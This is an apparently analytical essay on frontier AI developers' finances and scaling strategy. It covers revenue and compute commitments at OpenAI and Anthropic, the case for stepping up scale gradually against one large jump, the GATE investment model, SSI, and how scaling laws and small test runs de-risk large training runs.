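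OpenAI expected its revenue growth to slow. In late 2025, Epoch AI described OpenAI projections in which revenue grew 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, rising from $13 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. Revenue over those four years would total roughly $200 billion. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reports that OpenAI also projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028. Even if OpenAI met its revenue target, investors or lenders would have to cover the difference, along with salaries and other expenses.

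Epoch AI was sceptical about the target. It found no company that had grown from around $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion in three years. The fastest American companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI would probably have to scale back its plans for more computing hardware if it fell short. OpenAI has been ahead of schedule so far. The projection implied about $30 billion of revenue for 2026, and OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion by August. Anthropic's run rate has gone most of the way from $10 billion to $100 billion within a year.

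A developer's revenue can't grow faster than its compute spending indefinitely. For revenue to grow faster, the developer has to earn more from each dollar it spends on inference or use a larger share of its chips to serve customers. Earning more per dollar requires customers to pay more for the same amount of computation, or the developer to use its chips more efficiently. Using a larger share of chips for customers leaves a smaller share for training, and that shift has to end once nearly all the chips serve customers. If earnings per dollar and the customer share both stop rising, revenue and compute spending will grow at about the same rate. A developer that wants its compute to grow faster than its revenue will then have to depend more on investors.

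### Objections to counting model by model

The models in Amodei's example would earn much less if they lost their value quickly. Dubach argues in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could shorten the time a model has to earn money. If a rival releases a comparable open-weight model after six months, customers may stop paying a high price for the original. A model that would have earned twice its cost at a steady rate over a year would then only break even.

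Open-weight models are not far behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. A company's newer models can also take customers from its older ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 only about six months after GPT-4.5.

Competition has pushed prices down, but so far Anthropic has made up for it by selling more usage. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices offset only about a tenth of the growth from other sources. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers seem willing to pay a lot for a model that is a few months ahead, at least while each new model is much more useful than the last.

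Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly, because it charges mostly by usage and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue. But its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much.

A short earning period also makes it harder to save up for a single jump. A developer that stopped releasing models for several years would lose customers to its rivals, so it couldn't count on its old model's revenue to pay for much of the larger training run. Investors would have to provide nearly all of the money.

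Dubach also questions whether models would keep earning twice their cost as they became more expensive. Customers might pay ten times as much for a $1 billion model as for a $100 million one, but not ten times as much again for a $10 billion model. Amodei's example of a pharmaceutical company is only an illustration, and past revenue growth is only indirect evidence, because revenue can also grow when more people start using existing models.

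The industry's history suggests that m varies a great deal from one model to the next. OpenAI earned only about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion within about a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had a similar effect when they became good enough around the end of 2025, and that revenue growth could slow again until models pass another threshold. A developer that assumed m would stay at its recent level could easily spend too much on the next model. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But even at 47% a quarter, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year, faster than the long-run growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

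Amodei's example also leaves out failed training runs and research. A developer may train a model and never release it, or spend heavily on experiments that lead nowhere. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million after inference costs, but the company also spent $120 million on research and abandoned runs while developing it. The model looks profitable, but the company has lost $20 million overall. Dividing these costs between models would be somewhat arbitrary, since one experiment can improve several later models.

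Company accounts avoid this problem because they include all costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid for its research, staff, failures and successful models, and still made an operating profit of $974 million. This shows that Anthropic's models can earn enough to cover the costs that Amodei left out, though one good quarter doesn't prove that every future step will pay for itself. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 include the same kinds of costs, and its revenue covered well under half of them.

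## How much a company can risk on one training run

Developers have to order most of their computing capacity before they know what their next model will earn, so a company whose models have all been profitable can still go bankrupt by ordering too much for the next one. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave this risk as the reason for Anthropic's caution.

Patel couldn't reconcile that caution with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei thought there was about a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, by which he meant AI that could do the intellectual work of Nobel Prize winners on a huge scale. Patel said such work would be worth trillions of dollars, so Anthropic should want the biggest data centre it could get.

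### Wrong by one year

Amodei was less sure how quickly customers would pay for such a system than how soon it would exist. He thought the trillions in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, or conceivably five. But data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so at the start of 2026 Anthropic was already choosing its compute for 2027.

Anthropic's annual revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. Anthropic could then order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if it did so and revenue was only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. He thought it would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

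The table shows how much money Anthropic would have needed in each case, assuming that compute is the only cost and that revenue keeps growing after 2027 at the rate shown.

| Revenue at the end of 2027 | Growth per year after that | Time until revenue covers the bill | Money needed until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800bn (slightly below plan) | 10× | 5 weeks | $10bn |
| $250bn (fivefold growth) | 5× | 10 months | $395bn |
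| $100bn (one year late) | 10× | 12 months | $610bn |

Amodei's $800 billion case is ruinous only if growth stops there, so that the company loses $200 billion a year for five years. The other two cases support his argument better, because Anthropic would need roughly $400 billion to $600 billion within a year, and by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion in total. It would also be asking investors for the money just after missing its forecast.

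So Amodei chose to buy enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because Anthropic didn't have enough servers. Parekh's *AI* quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold that year, but its revenue grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026, close to the tenfold growth he had been afraid to rely on.

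Anthropic bought too little compute and had to make up the difference with expensive short-term compute, but it still made an operating profit in the second quarter. Buying too much is a much worse mistake, so a company has good reason to order less than its best guess of what it will need.

Lower demand can also leave more compute for training. Amodei gave a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, the company takes in $75 billion and loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of compute for training instead of $50 billion. A bad year for sales could therefore allow a larger training run than planned, if the company can still pay its bills.

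Patel suggested that a company expecting rapid progress should devote more than half of its compute to training. Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times larger. Since multiplying compute by a given factor brings a roughly equal improvement each time, the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. A company that spent everything on training would have no revenue to show investors when it needed money for the next year's compute.

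Patel still thought this caution suited someone who expected trillions in revenue in ten years, not three. Amodei pointed to the industry as a whole, which he estimated would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. He expected this to roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that comes to several trillion dollars a year. On these figures, the industry could reach that level of spending by tripling each year, without any company ordering it all at once.

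### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has since promised to spend far more than it could have afforded in February. Tully reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists seven infrastructure contracts together worth $630 billion, which presumably make up most of its roughly $895 billion in commitments. About 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

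The $630 billion is 63 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the start of 2026, but only about eight times its annual rate in October. If revenue stayed at October's rate of $80 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $330 billion by the end of 2030. That revenue and the $122 billion it already had in cash and short-term investments would just cover the $448 billion due by then, with almost nothing left for salaries. Anthropic could therefore survive a much worse surprise than the one in Amodei's trillion-dollar example, though probably not a large fall in revenue.

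OpenAI's plans were bigger relative to its income. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that its deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom covered 26 gigawatts of chips. At a building cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, this implied $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade, 100 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. These plans may be easier to scale back than Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts. But Epoch AI warned that other companies' investments depended on OpenAI becoming very valuable quickly enough for them to repay their debts. Even if OpenAI's revenue only grew more slowly than expected, some of those companies could be in trouble.

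The largest technology companies can risk more because they have other profitable businesses. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. Yet even these companies are approaching the limit of what they can fund from their own operations. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

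A developer can also get other companies to take on some of the risk. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders nevertheless provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, according to Epoch AI. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. They also release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so they never have the full amount at risk before the chips exist.

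These contracts pay for chips that a developer will use for several years to serve customers and train a series of models. The chips still have value if one training run fails, so a single run costs much less than the commitment needed to get the chips for it.

GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of the difference. If each of its 100,000 chips draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, using them for five months would cost around $1 billion at Amodei's price per gigawatt. The table scales this cost up for runs of the same length on similar chips, assuming prices don't fall.

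| Training compute | Chips | Cost of the run | Cost of a five-year chip contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | 100,000 | About $1bn | $10bn–$15bn |
| 10× Astra | 1 million | About $10bn | $100bn–$150bn |
| 100× Astra | 10 million | About $100bn | $1tn–$1.5tn |
| 1,000× Astra | 100 million | About $1tn | $10tn–$15tn |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading developer can afford a tenfold step. For a hundredfold step, the run alone would use up most of the cash Anthropic held in October, and the company would need a chip contract larger than its current seven combined. A thousandfold jump would cost far more than any leading developer could finance. Newer chips will reduce these costs, but a jump leaves less time for chips to improve than a series of steps does.

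### Stepping against jumping: an illustration

Even a company that can afford a jump might prefer to test a smaller model first. In an invented example, a large training run costs 100 and returns 200 if scaling works, which has a probability of 0.7. A smaller run costs 10 and reveals whether the large one will succeed.

If the company jumps, its expected profit is

0.7 × 200 − 100 = 40.

If it steps, it pays 10 for the smaller run and goes ahead with the large one only if the result is good. But stepping takes longer, and there is a probability q that a rival takes the whole prize during the delay. Assume the company has already paid for its large run by the time it finds out. Stepping is then worth

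−10 + 0.7 × [200(1 − q) − 100] = 60 − 140q.

With no rival, stepping is worth 60, which is 20 more than jumping, because the test costs an extra 10 but has a 30% chance of saving the company from wasting 100. Jumping is better once q exceeds about 14%. If the smaller model also earns 20 from customers, stepping is worth 80 − 140q and the threshold rises to about 29%.

The threshold depends heavily on how confident the company is that scaling will work.

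| Probability that scaling works | Jump if q exceeds (small model earns nothing) | Jump if q exceeds (small model earns 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 11% |

If the large run has a 0.9 chance of working, a test that costs 10 saves no more than 10 on average, so any risk of a rival getting ahead favours jumping. Companies that have seen scaling work many times have less reason to pay for another test, though they may still want the revenue from the smaller model.

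Expected profit also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. At the 14% threshold, both strategies have an expected profit of 40, but the jumper has a 30% chance of losing 100, while the stepper has a 30% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 110. A company that couldn't survive losing 100 would therefore keep stepping even when q is somewhat above 14%.

Patel's best objection to Amodei was also about competition. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than $300 billion, Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Similarly, the economist Ben Golub wrote in a review for Epoch AI that some firms may overinvest early to improve their chances of becoming a monopoly in markets where the winner takes nearly everything.

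The AI market hasn't worked that way so far. Anthropic's reported revenue was around a third of OpenAI's in mid-2025 and well above it a year later, which suggests that q is low for ordinary commercial models. It could be much higher near transformative AI, especially if the first company to build it could use it to improve its models faster than anyone else. A company that believed this might make one large jump even if it had always scaled up step by step before.

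### A model in which the world should spend far more

Epoch AI has also published an argument for investing much more and much earlier. In the economic model from *GATE* (2025), investment in computing hardware exceeds 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when the paper was published, and most of this spending comes before AI produces much value.

In the model, investment in chips and research increases the world's effective compute. Some of that compute trains larger AI models, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their work raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that a single planner makes all the investment decisions to benefit a typical household over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute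 it takes to automate each task, and enough compute eventually automates all of them.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment for 2025 in this model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous amount. The five American technology companies that build most AI infrastructure spent $381 billion on capital projects in 2025, less than a sixtieth of the model's figure.

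Uncertainty reduces the gap, but not by much. In one version, the planner initially sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and learns more only by training larger models, much as the stepper does in the illustration. This version also assumes that investors ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others. Investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to 15%, still about 40 times what the five companies spent. Potlogea and Ho suggested several other reasons why actual spending is so much lower, including possible regulation and the difficulty of automating physical work, but weren't sure which mattered most.

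Much of the answer may be that the planner can't go bankrupt. If automation arrives a year late, households consume less for a year and then benefit from it. A company in the same position may be unable to pay its creditors. The planner also has no rivals, so the model can't show whether competition would make companies invest more or less. *GATE* doesn't contradict Amodei, because an investment can be worthwhile for the world but too risky for any one company. A government might be able to make such an investment.

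The results also depend on assumptions that economists have criticised. On the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin said that the curve relating compute to automation had little justification. They also objected to using one number for how easily any task can substitute for any other, such as trimming a hedge for driving a bus. With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, and both put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand. Epoch AI itself said the model is unrealistic in immediately putting 20% of world output into AI.

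Other critics thought *GATE* was too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, argued that its assumptions effectively ignored AI that is much faster or better than people, including at AI research. Even the model's most aggressive preset produced a slower takeoff than the one he considered most likely. The paper leaves out shortages of training data, which could make additional compute less useful.

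Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, worked in the other direction, from what companies were spending to what they would have to believe for it to make sense. The same five companies expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027. To justify this, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter then assumed a 50% chance each year, for two years, of another increase of the same size. Depending on how many of these further increases occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Current investment is therefore compatible with a serious belief in transformative AI, provided that investors are also very unsure about it.

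### Cotra's spending forecast

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Cotra assumed that willingness to pay for a single training run would eventually level off at around 1% of GDP. Total spending on AI could be much higher.

Total spending has already passed that percentage. According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending at the five companies was 1.2% of American GDP in 2025 and on course for 2.4% in 2026. Total spending has also grown faster than the later part of Cotra's curve, which doubles every couple of years. Capital spending roughly doubled in a year, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year.

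Individual training runs still cost far less than Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP, which would be about $315 billion in 2026, so the ceiling hasn't limited any developer yet. If Astra cost around $1 billion, it used about 0.003% of GDP. From that level, spending per run would take about 17 years to reach the ceiling if it doubled every two years, but only about five if it tripled every year. Developers currently divide their money among many training runs, experiments and serving customers.

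### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing before it reaches safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, SSI planned to release no intermediate products. This "straight shot" was meant to protect its research from short-term commercial pressure.

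Investors funded SSI even though it had no revenue. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026) reports that SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025. According to PitchBook, it had raised $7 billion by July 2026, when its valuation was about $32 billion. Nvidia then agreed to invest, reportedly about $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips.

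SSI has raised money without customers, but far less than the leading companies. If the Nvidia investment is $5 billion, SSI has raised about $12 billion, slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. At Astra's estimated cost, spending all $12 billion on one run would buy about 12 times Astra's compute. SSI can't afford to get far ahead of its rivals by scale alone, so it would need a different method.

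Sutskever seems to have planned for that. He has argued that just enlarging current models brings diminishing returns, and that they are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. When SSI announced the Nvidia deal, he said it had research worth scaling up. This suggests that SSI tested its ideas on a smaller scale before seeking more hardware. It may be scaling up compute step by step, out of public view.

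SSI may also have dropped its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI planned to launch its first model within days. According to rumours, the model could keep learning after training by updating its own weights as it read new material. It is unclear whether SSI released it on schedule. If SSI does start releasing models before superintelligence, it will have moved closer to the incremental path, even though its investors had agreed to fund a straight shot.

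## How small training runs prepare large ones

Even a developer that plans to sell nothing along the way, as Safe Superintelligence did, has to train smaller models first. Its engineers have to choose a large model's design, data and settings before the run starts, and they can't afford to compare the options at full size. So they compare them on small models, measure how the results change with model size, and extrapolate to the large one.

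### Predicting a model's error

In pretraining, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of text it hasn't seen. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it the form

L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is the training compute, and engineers choose a, b and c to fit the results of small runs. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. Some loss, c, would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly.

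Microsoft AI fitted such a law for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *Universal scaling law* (2026), it is

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10^22)^−0.177.

Suppose an engineer doesn't know this formula but has trained three small models whose losses lie exactly on it.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss from the row above |
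| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 (measured) | 1.663 | |
| 10^21 (measured) | 1.339 | 0.324 |
| 10^22 (measured) | 1.124 | 0.215 |
| 10^23 (predicted) | 0.981 | 0.143 |
| 10^24 (predicted) | 0.885 | 0.095 |
| 10^25 (predicted) | 0.822 | 0.063 |

The second fall in loss is about two-thirds of the first. Under a law of this form, the fall shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in compute, so the engineer can continue the series and predict a loss of 0.822 at 10^25 FLOP. That run is a thousand times larger than the largest test, and all three tests together use about 0.1% of its compute.

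Small errors matter a lot over this distance. If the engineer measures the loss at 10^22 FLOP as 1.135, which is 1% too high, the same method predicts about 0.873 at 10^25. The true curve reaches that loss with a seventh of the compute. More test runs reduce the error, but in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that independent estimates of the same law still diverge far from the data, mainly because their values of c differ. Their own law was accurate for a model about eight times the size of the largest one they had fitted, and they warned against extrapolating much further.

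*Universal scaling law* reports a longer extrapolation, of about 130-fold, that predicted MAI-Base-2's final loss to within 0.3%. On Microsoft's curve at 10^25 FLOP, a 0.3% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%. The forecast was easier than one made before the large run, though, because it used a few early measurements from that run.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

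OpenAI made a harder forecast in 2023. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

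The method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. It therefore can't forecast an ability that first appears in the large model. Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

Low loss also doesn't guarantee a product customers prefer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was the next point on the scaling curve. Yet Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They add that two models with the same loss have similar abilities only if they were trained on the same data, and developers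 often change their data.

### Choosing settings for a larger model

The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the model's parameters. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the run wastes compute. The best value usually changes with model size, so engineers need a rule for using the best value found on small models to choose the value for large ones.

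Developers can find by experiment how the learning rate should change as models grow. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, found that the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each word). The smallest model had 0.88 billion active parameters and a learning rate of 8 × 10^−4. The flagship had 23 billion, about 26 times as many, so the rule gives 8 × 10^−4 / √26, or about 1.6 × 10^−4, and the engineers used 1.4 × 10^−4.

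Alternatively, engineers can set up the model so that the best base learning rate hardly changes with the network's width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that widening a network normally changes the relative size of each update. Maximal update parametrisation keeps that size steady by adjusting the starting weights and dividing the base rate by the width. Engineers can then find the best base rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

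That covers a larger model, but not a longer training run. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings did not carry over to longer training without adjustment. A much larger run normally involves both a larger model and longer training. If model size and data grow at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in compute means about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much data.

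Large models need less careful tuning than small ones. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. With 16 combinations per model size, the results were too noisy to estimate the scaling law, and the estimate became accurate only with 256.

The best option for a small model can be the worst for a large one. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures of training data and predicted that the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion, because maths and question-and-answer data helped small models quickly but then stopped helping. They noticed this only because they had compared trends across several model sizes.

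### What goes wrong at full scale

Thousands of chips usually work on the same training step and wait for each other, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about every 44 hours, and one on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. A run on a million chips would stop more than once every three minutes, so if each restart took ten minutes, it would make almost no progress.

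Engineers can do this calculation in advance, but they can't easily predict what kinds of failure they will see. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on a talk by the people who trained the model, reports that both the number and the variety of failures were a problem, especially early in the life of new hardware. Some failures don't stop the run. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes servers on the Aurora supercomputer that kept working but produced invalid numbers, which could spread into the saved copies of the model.

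OpenAI spent about a year preparing to train GPT-4.5, including several "very large de-risking runs", according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same talk. OpenAI still started the GPT-4.5 run with many unsolved problems. Training was at first so slow that the projected finish was two years away, until engineers fixed some of the problems while the run continued.

One bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps. When the team voted on the likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, on a code path that most users never reach. Fixing it also resolved several other faults that had seemed unrelated. A short test on a small cluster could easily have missed the bug, or crashed once without anyone investigating.

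New hardware brings its own software problems. The developer Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on brand-new Nvidia B300 chips. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), early test versions of a new PyTorch release did not fully support the chips and later ones ran more slowly, so the engineers had to search for one that worked well.

Training can also become numerically unstable, and the loss suddenly jumps. Engineers then return to an earlier saved copy of the model and try again. In the first phase of training K2-Horizon's flagship, which has 375 billion parameters in total, they had to go back further than the latest copy 13.8 times per 100,000 steps. Four of the five smaller models needed this at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps. At one point the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and it kept jumping at almost the same step when the engineers resumed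 from the latest copy. They got past it by going back 3,500 steps, but more jumps followed soon afterwards.

Size was probably not the only cause. The 7-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 32-billion-parameter one, and the flagship lacked a stabilising component that four of the smaller models had. Careful monitoring can also help. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) identifies three common kinds of instability in large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. After its engineers dealt with them, the loss jumped only once in the entire run.

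A shortage of data is easy to miss in small runs because they don't need much. K2-Horizon's flagship trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A run with a thousand times the compute would need nearly 500 trillion if data kept pace with model size. The team collected about 6.8 trillion tokens of web text, and the model family's training data already included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Developers can reuse text, and Microsoft AI made its small runs repeat data as often as the large one would, so that they would show the effect of repetition. OpenAI's researchers said that with GPT-4.5, data rather than compute became the main limit for some parts of their work.

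### How much compute goes to experiments

The final training run is a small part of developers' research and development spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies.

| Developer and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5bn | 9.6% |
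| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so only part of it went to preparing larger runs. The figures also measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. The total for OpenAI relies on Epoch AI's guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years.

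Denain and Wu expected MiniMax and Z.ai to need fewer experiments than OpenAI, since they could learn from what had already worked for the leading companies. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

By 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, they used only about 5% of the company's total.

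### Test runs don't have to become products

A test run can show that a learning rate works or that a cluster is reliable without producing a model anyone would want to use, and engineers can stop it once they have the answer. OpenAI, for example, never had to sell the models from its de-risking runs for GPT-4.5. The engineering argument is therefore a good reason to train a series of models, but not a good reason to release them.

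A company can also afford to keep the series of test runs private. For a $500 million final run, a test a tenth of the size would cost about $50 million, or 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A company planning a single jump could run the same tests as one scaling up step by step and keep the results to itself. It would give up the revenue and customer feedback from intermediate models, but its engineers could be just as well prepared.

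### How large a jump the tests would allow

For pretraining, scaling laws alone would allow a very large jump. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, while the actual increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was only 68-fold. The computing systems used for training are a tighter limit. GPT-4.5 was an attempt at a tenfold increase, and OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that this was about as much as the company's earlier software could handle. He thought the next tenfold increase would need a system that coped with failures much better. The OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* describes how OpenAI has since removed one of the key barriers to larger runs with a new network.

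Hardware failures depend more on the number of chips than on the total FLOP, so a developer can also test a full cluster for a few days. A three-day test would use about 1% of the compute of a nine-month run. It would catch many hardware faults and software bugs, but not problems that develop later. About half of the loss jumps that remained in K2-Horizon's final training histories came after the first 40% of a run. The developer would also have to get all the chips before the test, so a bad result would come too late to save most of the money.

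A hundredfold jump in pretraining therefore looks technically feasible with enough private testing. A thousandfold jump would be a gamble, mainly because nobody could be sure that the hardware and software would work together at that scale.

Reinforcement learning makes a large jump riskier, because researchers know less about how it scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, called the methodology "more art than science". They modelled the share of problems a model solves as

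R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. Different training methods have different ceilings, and a method that looks better in a small run can be worse in a large one. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

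The ceiling is hard to estimate from small runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the same results, one that levels off and one that keeps rising steadily. Both fitted well, but they diverged at higher compute, and neither was consistently better at predicting later results. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 50% over a tenfold increase in compute. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80% after another thousandfold increase, but with a ceiling of 61% it would gain at most 11 points instead of 30.

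Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, and did the same for a second run over a nearly threefold increase in compute. These extrapolations were short compared with OpenAI's for GPT-4. The runs were also tiny by current standards, since GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips used 100,000 GPU-hours every hour. Developers may have much better unpublished data.

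Longer forecasts are possible in some settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions over increases of up to a hundredfold, but for programs learning to play two games rather than language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss helped predict how well small language models did after reinforcement learning, so pretraining forecasts may also help predict the results of that later stage.

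When reinforcement learning used only 1% of a model's training compute, a bad forecast of how it would scale put little of the budget at risk. If it uses half, a developer planning a thousandfold jump has to extrapolate the results of reinforcement learning far beyond any scale researchers have publicly tested in language models. A careful developer would want test runs much closer to the final size, perhaps a tenth of it, but could still keep those runs private.

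## How large a single jump could be

A developer's largest possible jump depends on how many chips it can gather and how long it can run them. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak. At 40% of that speed for 100 days, it completes

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

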